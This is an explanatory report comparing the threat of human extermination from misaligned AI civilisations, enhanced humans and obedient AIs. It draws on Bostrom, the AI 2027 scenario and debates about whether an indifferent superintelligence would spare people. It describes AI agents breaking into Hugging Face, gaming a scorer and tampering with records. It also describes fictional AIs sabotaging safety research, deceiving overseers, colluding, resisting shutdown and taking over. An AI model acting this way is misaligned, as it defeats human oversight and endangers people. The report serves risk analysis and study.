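# Would AI civilisations exterminate humans? The threat compared with that from enhanced humans and from obedient AIs

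## The three possibilities and how to compare them

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but since the 1950s mathematicians, philosophers and novelists have asked what would happen to ordinary people once such systems existed. Their answers range from permanent plenty to the death of everyone. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) expected a good enough machine to design a better one, and thought the resulting "explosion" could lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

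Good's remedy doesn't specify whom the machines would serve. A machine that does exactly what its owner wants is safe for the owner, but the owner could use it against everyone else. The superior mind could also be a person whose abilities have been raised far above the human range by genes, implants or software. How much we should worry that AIs with aims of their own might exterminate humans depends partly on how that danger compares with these other two.

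### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

Good gave his idea its standard form in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed every human intellect could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quotes this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and calls the result a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

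An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress outruns human understanding and control. An explosion could run for some time and then stall before reaching that point.

Vinge saw several routes to superhuman minds. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might also become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He called these last two routes, the human ones, intelligence amplification. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, treats the difference between the machine and human routes as fundamental. He found that careful accounts of the singularity all involve acceleration, a break in history and superintelligence, but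 describe two distinct events, a singularity of machines and a singularity of enhanced humans. Writers usually present the machine version as a threat to human existence and the human version as a triumph over disease and ageing. Eden blames much of the public confusion on people who never say which version they mean.

The appeal of a singularity of enhanced humans depends on whether one is enhanced. Some people take part in it, whereas a singularity of machines excludes all humans. Those who stay unenhanced are in much the same position in either case, except that the beings superior to them are enhanced humans instead of machines.

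### Where the claims stand in late 2026

Several people who run AI companies say that the singularity has come. Sam Altman of OpenAI said so on a podcast in July 2026, and Elon Musk agreed. When a reporter asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell whether he agreed, he answered "No, and nor does Altman" (TechCentral, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*). In October Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published in *Import AI 477* the lecture in which he told an International Monetary Fund audience that "the singularity is here". He cited AI's contribution to software, mathematics, biology and laboratory work, and predicted from it that science as a whole would speed up. That is a weaker claim than Vinge's, since people can understand and direct science that is merely faster. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive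 scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the word, and he finds their claim false on every definition he tries.

Whether an intelligence explosion is approaching is easier to assess. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define one as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and Clark, all writing in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. Much of their case depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. It measures whether, once AI does all the research, the growing supply of AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If *r* is below 1, progress fades. At exactly 1 it continues at the same rate, and above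 1 it accelerates while *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, drawn from the history of three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

Computing power may well be another obstacle. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments on computers, and if those experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot set off an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled. Overall, they judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close to it.

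Forecasts shortened again in November. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work. By this they mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 at a little under 50%. These are informed guesses, and the record of earlier ones is a reason for some caution. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before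 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which could still prove right.

### Three arrangements of power

One possibility is that the superior minds are AIs with their own aims. Such AIs are misaligned if their aims differ from those their makers intended. Many such AIs, or many copies of one, would form an AI civilisation once they ran their own economy and industry without needing humans. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, a consequence he thought Good had missed.

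In another possibility, the superior minds are transhumans, people with abilities far above the human range. The extreme case is the upload, a working software copy of a particular human brain, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em". Vinge hoped that this route, which starts from human minds, would prove clearly safer, but by the end of his essay he was no longer sure. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind that engineers built from scratch might turn out kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

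The remaining possibility is obedient AIs, which some writers call servile. They do what their human controllers want and pursue no aims of their own. Vinge imagined a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities and doubted that anyone could keep one. He argued that rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able than machines without such rules, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He also argued that confinement would fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would have what it experiences as years to devise "helpful advice" that would also free it.

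If AIs nevertheless remain obedient, the danger comes from whoever gives them orders. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks within and between states and companies work only while no actor can vastly out-think the others. They also point out that a government that automates its key functions needs fewer people to cooperate for it to seize or keep power.

### Four outcomes

Discussions of these dangers often group different outcomes together. Chan and colleagues write of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", and other authors also combine the two, but the difference would matter a good deal to people alive at the time.

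| Outcome | What happens to people | How it might come about |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human dies | A deliberate attack, or industry that makes the planet unlivable as a side effect |
| Mass death with survivors | Many or most people die and some live on | A war or an epidemic that stops short of killing everyone |
| Confinement or dependence | People live where, and on what, the stronger party allows | A reserve, or an income that the stronger party can cut off |
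| Disempowerment without violence | People live, perhaps well, and no longer influence the future | Humans hand their work and offices to AIs step by step |

This report also distinguishes between extermination, takeover and disempowerment. Extermination is the deliberate killing of all or nearly all humans, so it can leave survivors, and extinction can happen without it. In a takeover, AIs gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, however many people die afterwards. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the future, with or without deaths. The last row of the table covers only peaceful disempowerment, but people in a reserve would also have lost their influence.

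The rows are not ranked. Vinge thought extinction was possible but might not be the most frightening prospect. He could imagine human-level minds surviving as components of larger systems. Some of these minds might have a one-sided dedication that would have put them "in a mental hospital in our era".

### Intelligence, goals and the reasons that most goals share

Nearly every argument about what a superintelligence would do draws on two ideas. The standard statement of both is *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012).

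The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal might be. An accountant, for example, can use the same training to keep a hospital's books or to hide a fraudster's money, so an observer can't tell from her skill which she will do. Bostrom extends the point to goals far outside the human range, such as those of an AI whose only aim might be to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi. He thinks such simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values.

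An old objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would grasp what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A mind could have a great deal of that skill and still lack whatever faculty perceives moral truth, even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully understands them. The reply works, but it relies on a narrow definition of intelligence and shows only that an intelligent machine could be unkind, so kindness can't be inferred from intelligence. Orthogonality provides no estimate of how often engineers would in fact end up with an unkind machine.

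According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but people with quite different plans all do it because the trouble that follows from not filing would upset any of those plans. An AI with a goal that lies in the future would similarly have reason to stay in operation, keep its goal from being altered, become more intelligent, improve its technology and gather resources. For example, an AI that wants only digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers, and none after somebody switches it off. Humans are relevant to these intermediate goals because, as Bostrom puts it, they "might constitute potential threats" and "certainly constitute physical resources".

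Modest goals offer less protection than they seem to. An AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as it did not have to give up anything it valued to do so. Impatience does not help much either. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives the next period relative to this one. An agent with a low discount factor cares little about resources it will collect in the distant future. But Bostrom argues that it cares equally little about what it will have to give up in the distant future to collect them, so expansion can remain worthwhile.

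But he says the case for unlimited expansion is clearest for an agent that can acquire resources very easily and has no rivals of similar strength. If there are such rivals, he concedes, the agent also faces strategic considerations that nobody yet understands well.

An incident in July 2026 shows the pattern on a small scale. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, to work on tests of hacking skill. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. They were trying to succeed at a test that humans had set them, and access and concealment were useful for that. Marcus objects that OpenAI had left its ordinary safeguards off, so the episode is weak evidence about what AIs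 do under normal restraints. It is better evidence that AIs pursuing a goal humans gave them can take steps that nobody asked for.

Bostrom also lists three ways of predicting what a superintelligence would want, which fit the three arrangements rather well. If its designers are competent enough to give it the goal they intend, as people hope to do with obedient AI, we can predict what it wants from that goal. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. If an AI's aims are unknown, we can rely only on the convergent reasons.

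### Five questions for every case

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, come nearest to an existing comparison. They sort expert opinion by whether the first builders of superintelligence will control it and dominate everyone else, whether humanity will lose control and face extinction or permanent disempowerment, or whether AI will replace much human work without overturning civilisation. Transhumans have no place in their scheme. Eden separates machines from enhanced humans and leaves it open whether anyone can control the machines. Vinge touches on all three arrangements without testing them against a common standard. The comparison of all three is therefore this reference's own. It asks the same five questions of each case:

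1. Does the stronger party have a motive to kill?
2. Does it have the means?
3. Does it need living humans?
4. How fast does its power grow?
5. Can the weaker party still change the result?

A motive for exterminating humans need not involve hatred. Eden reports that almost all serious writers on AI reject the malevolent robot of film and worry instead about indifference, like that of a builder towards an anthill on the site. Transhumans and the owners of obedient AIs might also be indifferent, and they have the human motives of fear, greed and revenge as well.

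The means of attack are a separate matter, because even a superior mind has to act on the physical world. Attack may have the advantage over defence there. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

A party with both the motive and the means to exterminate people may still hold back if it needs them. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, taxpayers and clerks, and an AI without factories of its own would depend on people to run the power stations. Vinge reports the engineer Eric Drexler's suggestion that governments with sufficiently advanced technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

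How fast power grows determines how long any such restraint lasts and how much warning the weaker party gets. Bostrom's argument implies that early good behaviour is poor evidence of how an AI will behave later. An AI that cooperates because cooperation serves its goal would stop as soon as it expected to do better by destroying humans. The same is true of any human or machine that holds back purely for advantage.

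Whether the weaker party can still change the result depends on what it can do and what it knows. Marcus maintains that people can switch off today's AI systems if they want to. That is probably true of the machines themselves, but people also need to know which systems to switch off. In July, OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the intruders until days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

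## AI 2027: one story with a hostile ending and an obedient ending

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is one of the most specific accounts of an AI takeover. The story runs almost month by month from 2025 and splits into two endings in October 2027. In one ending, misaligned AIs take over the world and exterminate humanity. In the other, the AIs stay obedient and a small committee commands them. Both endings start from the same companies, machines and rivalry between the United States and China, so a reader can compare the threat from hostile AIs with the threat from obedient ones, with most other things equal. Neither ending involves transhumans, the third threat in this report.

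Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a very strong record, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the hostile "race" ending first, by working out what seemed most likely to happen next at each stage. The obedient "slowdown" ending came later and was harder to write, because the story was by then in "a rather difficult situation" and they wanted a good outcome from it. The race ending is therefore closer to what they expected, and the slowdown ending is their best guess at a way out, but they recommend neither. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, although every added detail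 makes a story less likely to come true.

### From faster research to a vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AIs mainly to speed up AI research. In early 2026 its Agent-1 makes the search for better algorithms 50% faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and a month later Chinese spies steal it for DeepCent, their country's leading AI company. Agent-3 follows in March and writes software better than any human. It also reasons in long strings of numbers instead of English, so researchers can no longer read its thoughts. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Each is better at AI research than any person and thinks about fifty times as fast, and together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

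*AI 2027* explains fairly carefully why Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trains it mostly to succeed at hard tasks and only a little to be honest. Except on a narrow range of questions with checkable answers, the training process can't distinguish honest claims from ones that merely look honest, so it rewards both. Agent-3 at first gathers information, resources and influence to finish its work, but training reinforces these habits until it pursues them for their own sake. This goes further than Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence, in which such goals remain means to something else. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, and its own training strengthens these habits. It cares about what people want roughly as much as most people care about what insects want. A single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being switched off, since that happens all the time, but the collective tries to survive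 for much the same reasons that human organisations do.

OpenBrain finds signs of the problem but no proof. Agent-3, which monitors its successor, reports that Agent-4 seems to be sabotaging safety research, and probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires. A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and worried researchers ask it to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee splits 6–4. In one ending the majority votes to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes to stop.

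### The race ending

In the race ending, the majority votes to carry on. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-5 wins people's trust largely by being useful to them. It has read the company's internal messages, so it knows what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. By December 2027 members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting it, most of them for hours a day. It could plausibly stage a coup by then, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it prefers to gain influence gradually through existing institutions. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. They also think that December, a month of great public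 optimism, was probably the last in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned too, and it recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two have different aims, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, so the generals take people out of the chain of command, and both governments create special economic zones where the AIs can build factories without the usual regulations. By the end of 2028 the factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It supposedly wants America and China to flourish, but it actually carries out a compromise between the two misaligned AIs.

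The replacement works without trust on either side. A side that cheated when 30% of its computers already ran the new AI would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as everything its opponent has. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique, finds the pact implausible because Agent-5 is so much stronger than DeepCent-2 and the two would struggle to negotiate. But it may still make sense to offer a weaker party a deal if that party has weapons and understands what the stronger one is doing. The critique's better objection is that Agent-4 might refuse to build Agent-5 without firm guarantees about Agent-5's aims. Agent-4 faces the same problem that OpenBrain failed to solve, and the race ending depends on Agent-4 solving it within weeks.

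After the peace deal, most diseases are cured, poverty ends, and people with no real work left to do receive a luxurious basic income. Every week without treachery makes them more confident. Consensus-1 waits because gathering more power makes it surer of success. By early 2030 its factories have filled the economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and for about three months they spread around the areas where people live. In mid-2030 it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment". It releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the few survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival.

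### What the killing adds

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objects that the killing adds almost nothing to the AIs' chance of takeover in this story. By 2030 Consensus-1 already controls the armies and factories and has captured the governments. Killing large numbers of people earlier would have made the outcome less certain and might have provoked a stronger response, while the AIs could simply wait and grow more powerful. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would have more reason to kill during a takeover, because they would find it harder to win otherwise. He also thinks that if there were many rival AIs in different situations, it would be more likely that at least one of them stood to gain from mass death.

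If he is right, the deaths need a separate explanation from the takeover. In the story, people die because they are in the way. But an AI that is about to spread through the solar system could instead move everyone into a small part of the Earth and accept some delay. Consensus-1 kills them anyway because it inherits aims in which living people count for practically nothing. Someone could accept every step of the race ending up to 2029 and still reject the last one, on the grounds that a real AI would probably care about people at least slightly. Greenblatt guesses that about half of all living people would die after a misaligned takeover, but he doesn't think extinction is the usual result.

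### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the majority votes to stop and reassess. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, then questions isolated copies about their research. Because the copies can't coordinate their lies, they contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it thinks in English, so people can read any plot before it gets far. It speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Researchers use it to test many training methods and find one that produces the intended goals. Safer-2 has those goals, and each version helps to design and check the next. Safer-4 reaches superintelligence in April 2028. By then AIs have written most of the safety tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and the human experts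 disagree about whether it is.

Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about the technical work. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, goes further and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in it. The post praises the forecast as a whole but treats only the race ending as realistic. It is easy to see why, since in the slowdown ending OpenBrain gives up its lead, takes about three months to solve a problem that had defeated it before, and still reaches superintelligence ahead of China.

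OpenBrain can do this partly because the President makes the five next-largest American AI companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. In return, the heads of those companies join the project's leadership. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, and Safer-4 answers to them. The whole committee must approve any change to its goals. Each member can also read all the others' conversations with the AI, which makes it hard to use the AI to plot against colleagues.

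In the 2028 election, the committee decides to give both main candidates the same help from the AI. It could have decided otherwise, and the public has little idea how much power the committee holds. When voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, he alludes to a group of experts and technocrats but gives no details. *AI 2027* leaves open what the committee eventually does. Some members might alert Congress to a plot, after which control could spread to Congress and perhaps back to the public. Or the committee might purge its objectors and end democracy, using a strategy from the AI that has very little risk of failure. It could then probably keep power indefinitely.

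DeepCent-2 is misaligned in this ending too. In July 2028 it contacts Safer-4 without the Chinese leadership's knowledge and admits its misalignment. It wants to pursue interesting research forever and to colonise the stars for resources, and it considers the Chinese population "an annoying impediment". The two AIs divide the resources of space according to their strength, with most going to Safer-4 and its American partners. DeepCent-2 leaves the Earth to Safer-4 and, in return for a few per cent more of space, agrees to the overthrow of the Chinese government. They then draft a decoy peace treaty for the public. The system that enforces the decoy also secretly enforces the real bargain. Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. In 2030 a bloodless, drone-assisted coup brings down the Chinese Communist Party. Elections follow,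 and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

DeepCent-2 has the same reason to remove people that Consensus-1 has in the race ending, but nobody dies as a result. The stronger AI serves people who want to live, and DeepCent-2, the weaker one, accepts a deal in which people give up little at the time. In this story, people can survive a misaligned superintelligence as long as a stronger, obedient one bargains for them, though almost none of them know the terms.

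### The five questions applied to both endings

| Question | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Motive to kill | People get in the way of the AIs' expansion | The committee shows none. DeepCent-2 has one and accepts resources in space instead |
| Means | Biological weapons, drones and a robot industry | Comparable weapons and robots, mostly under the committee's command |
| Need for living humans | Ends once robots can build and run the factories | Ends in much the same way |
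| Speed | Superintelligence in December 2027, extermination in mid-2030 | Superintelligence in April 2028, a new world order by about 2030 |
| Chance to change the result | Probably gone after December 2027 | Remains with the committee, and with the public if the committee splits |

The two endings differ much less in means than in motive. The obedient AIs also fill the world with robots, and Safer-3 tells its makers that it could probably destroy the biosphere. The power to exterminate humans therefore still exists, but about fifteen people control it. In the story, everyone else survives because those people don't want to use it that way.

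Human labour also gives people less protection than one might expect. In 2028 the AIs still depend on workers to assemble the factories, following instructions on their phones and augmented-reality glasses. The workers have the most bargaining power at this stage, but they also have the least reason to use it because they earn very good money, even though the machines they are building will replace them.

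In the slowdown ending, where the AIs are obedient, people outside the United States live comfortably but lose power without violence, a worse outcome than the ending's happy tone implies. Safer-4 expects one day to fill the universe with colonies for "Americans and their allies". The Chinese leadership loses its country through a deal it never learns about, and other governments have no seat on the committee.

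### How the pace has held up

Kokotajlo and colleagues made their predictions concrete so that people could later judge them. According to AXRP's interview with Lifland, the overall timeline was based on Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. By publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human programmers was 2030. In July 2025 they revised their model and moved its median a year and a half later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

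Since then the forecasts have moved back towards the story's dates. The latest 2026 update by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and in the story OpenBrain has a comparable system in August of that year. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is also close to the story, in which AIs have doubled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research by January 2027. This comparison is rough because METR's range is wide and the story's figure leaves out gains from additional computing power. The story's timing therefore looks more accurate in late 2026 than it did a year earlier, but the stages that matter most for extermination are all still in the future.

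The assumption of a single leading company has held up less well. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the original, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it, compared with three to nine months in the original. With competitors that close, a committee that voted to slow down would probably lose the lead within weeks, which makes the slowdown ending harder to reach.

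According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Larsen and his colleagues have since proposed an alternative they prefer to both endings, in which the United States and China agree on a "verified slowdown" as part of a deal among all the major powers. The change that takes about a year in their story would then take perhaps a decade.

### What AIs did together in July 2026

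Both endings depend on whether AIs side with one another. Agent-4 conspires with its successor, the American and Chinese systems secretly strike bargains, and OpenBrain catches Agent-4 only after separating its copies. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence of how present systems behave. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined more than a thousand transcripts after spending six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt also criticised the killing in the race ending. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove non-public information from their report.

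OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test. The 1,200 or so that used the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined in quickly.

Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They worked together to fool the program that would score them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked, and much less to steal correct answers. They understood that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents joined because they thought the research would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

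Some agents ran experiments to get results that would be useful to the rest, even though this put their own tasks at risk. Others tried to recruit agents that had little working budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard to volunteer. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. This looks a little like Agent-4's collective, whose members don't mind being switched off as long as the whole carries on. But the July agents also duplicated one another's work, and their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

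None of this shows an intent to exterminate anyone. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which did not depend on whether anyone lived or died. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw where agents reasoned about falsifying their records, they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. Activity had fallen sharply by July 13, after many of the runs had ended and the break-in had produced little that helped with the scorer. In the race ending, by contrast, Agent-5 and then Consensus-1 spend more than two years accumulating power for their own purposes. An inclination to help fellow agents cheat on a test also falls short of a pact between rival systems against their owners.

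The episode does weaken the hopeful assumption that separate AIs will stay separate unless somebody tells them to cooperate. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, called it "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last. The slowdown ending relies on keeping copies of an AI apart and reading what they think. In July the separation failed, but the agents still reasoned in English, so the investigators could read why they had joined the attack. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected such access to disappear in 2027 and wrote that their story would be considerably more optimistic if it lasted.

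## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would kill humans

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 kills people because they are in its way. Whether a real AI in that position would do the same depends on how much it would gain by killing everyone and how much, if anything, it would give up to avoid killing them. A small group of AI safety researchers has argued about both amounts since 2023, mostly in blog posts and comments. Nearly all of them expect that a superintelligence would eventually kill humans if it cared nothing for them and had no outside reason to spare them, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to care that little.

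### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the standard argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He assumes an AI that is truly indifferent to people and other sentient life, and that can achieve its goals better with more resources. He gives three reasons why it would kill everyone, and thinks the conclusion would hold even if one of them were wrong.

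One reason an indifferent superintelligence might kill humans is that living things contain useful matter and energy. Soares quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". He recalls, though he hasn't checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to that area in a day. Extra energy would let the AI think faster and launch its space probes sooner. Even small gains in time would matter to an AI that wanted to reach distant galaxies, because the universe is expanding and more of them move out of reach the longer it waits.

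Soares argues that an indifferent AI would use the biosphere for energy even though there is far more elsewhere in the solar system. It could mine asteroids as well, so it would take both as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than it took to collect. The logic is sound, but the biosphere's energy is, by his own figure, only ten days' worth of the Earth's sunlight. The Sun gives off that much in less than half a thousandth of a second, so the living world would matter as fuel only to an AI that had not yet built collectors in space.

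Another reason is that industrial growth would ruin the human habitat, killing people as a side effect. Soares imagines the AI surrounding the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all its light, which would freeze the Earth. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who replied to Soares at length, thinks a more mundane threat is both more important and more plausible, namely that the by-products of very rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate.

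The last reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to monitor all of them indefinitely while they tried to evade surveillance. This is a motive for deliberate extermination, since capable survivors could try again to build a rival.

A common reply is that humans have not killed off the cows. Soares answers that people keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that the number of horses fell dramatically once cars arrived. An AI's need for living humans would similarly end once it could turn their atoms into better workers or trading partners. The horses that remain are alive largely because some people like horses. Soares accepts that an AI that liked people in this way would not kill them, so his three reasons make up only half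 of a case for extinction, as he repeatedly pointed out to his critics. The other half is an argument that AIs will be indifferent. He thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its aims, is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

### The price of sparing people

Christiano complained that Soares had not put numbers on any of this. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. If so, an AI that cared about people even very slightly might let them live.

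The cost of sunlight is the easiest part to calculate. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. By the time the Sun's light reaches the Earth, at a distance *d* of about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *R*² ÷ 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

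An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach the Earth would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output.

People who want AI development to go faster sometimes conclude that a superintelligence would not bother to take the tiny fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), disagrees and compares the superintelligence to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to anyone who points out how rich he is, because he would rather spend it on something he wants. Even if he spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

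Yudkowsky also points out that an AI that did want people to live could sustain them with very little of the solar system's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, or about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI could keep people in sealed habitats and still take nearly all of the Earth's sunlight.

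If an AI means to spread to other galaxies, sparing humans would set it back mainly by delaying it. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt supposes that the AI expands at full speed until its industry can build shelters, pauses while it moves everyone into them, and then carries on. The pause would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year, and he thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach. Keeping the Earth habitable would mean sacrificing more, though probably still less than a billionth, while keeping people only as uploads might mean sacrificing about a trillionth. After that, even giving humanity a whole star for good would add almost nothing to the AI's losses.

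Christiano's guess for the delay is also closer to a month than to a year. He adds that anyone who expects AI to develop as explosively as Soares's institute does should guess hours or days. Very fast growth would leave people the least time to react, but it would also shorten the wait for an AI willing to wait.

These figures assume a very patient AI. Greenblatt says his argument breaks down if a month's delay would lose the AI much more than one part in a million of what it values, which corresponds to a monthly discount factor below 0.999999. An investor who discounts the future by 3% a year loses 2,500 parts in a million by waiting a month. For an AI that impatient, a billionth's worth of concern for people would fall far short of outweighing the loss from the delay. Greenblatt replies that such an AI would also be less interested in taking over, since much of the value would have faded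 by the time it won, and more willing to accept a deal from humans.

Dealing with the threat from a rival AI would also take few resources. According to Christiano, even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. These points largely answer Soares's last reason if the AI has already won, but they are much weaker if it is still struggling to win and has no guards to spare.

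### What it means to care slightly

Christiano observes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist and many other things they care about only a little. He thinks most minds would have some minor concerns like these, and that humans could easily be one of them.

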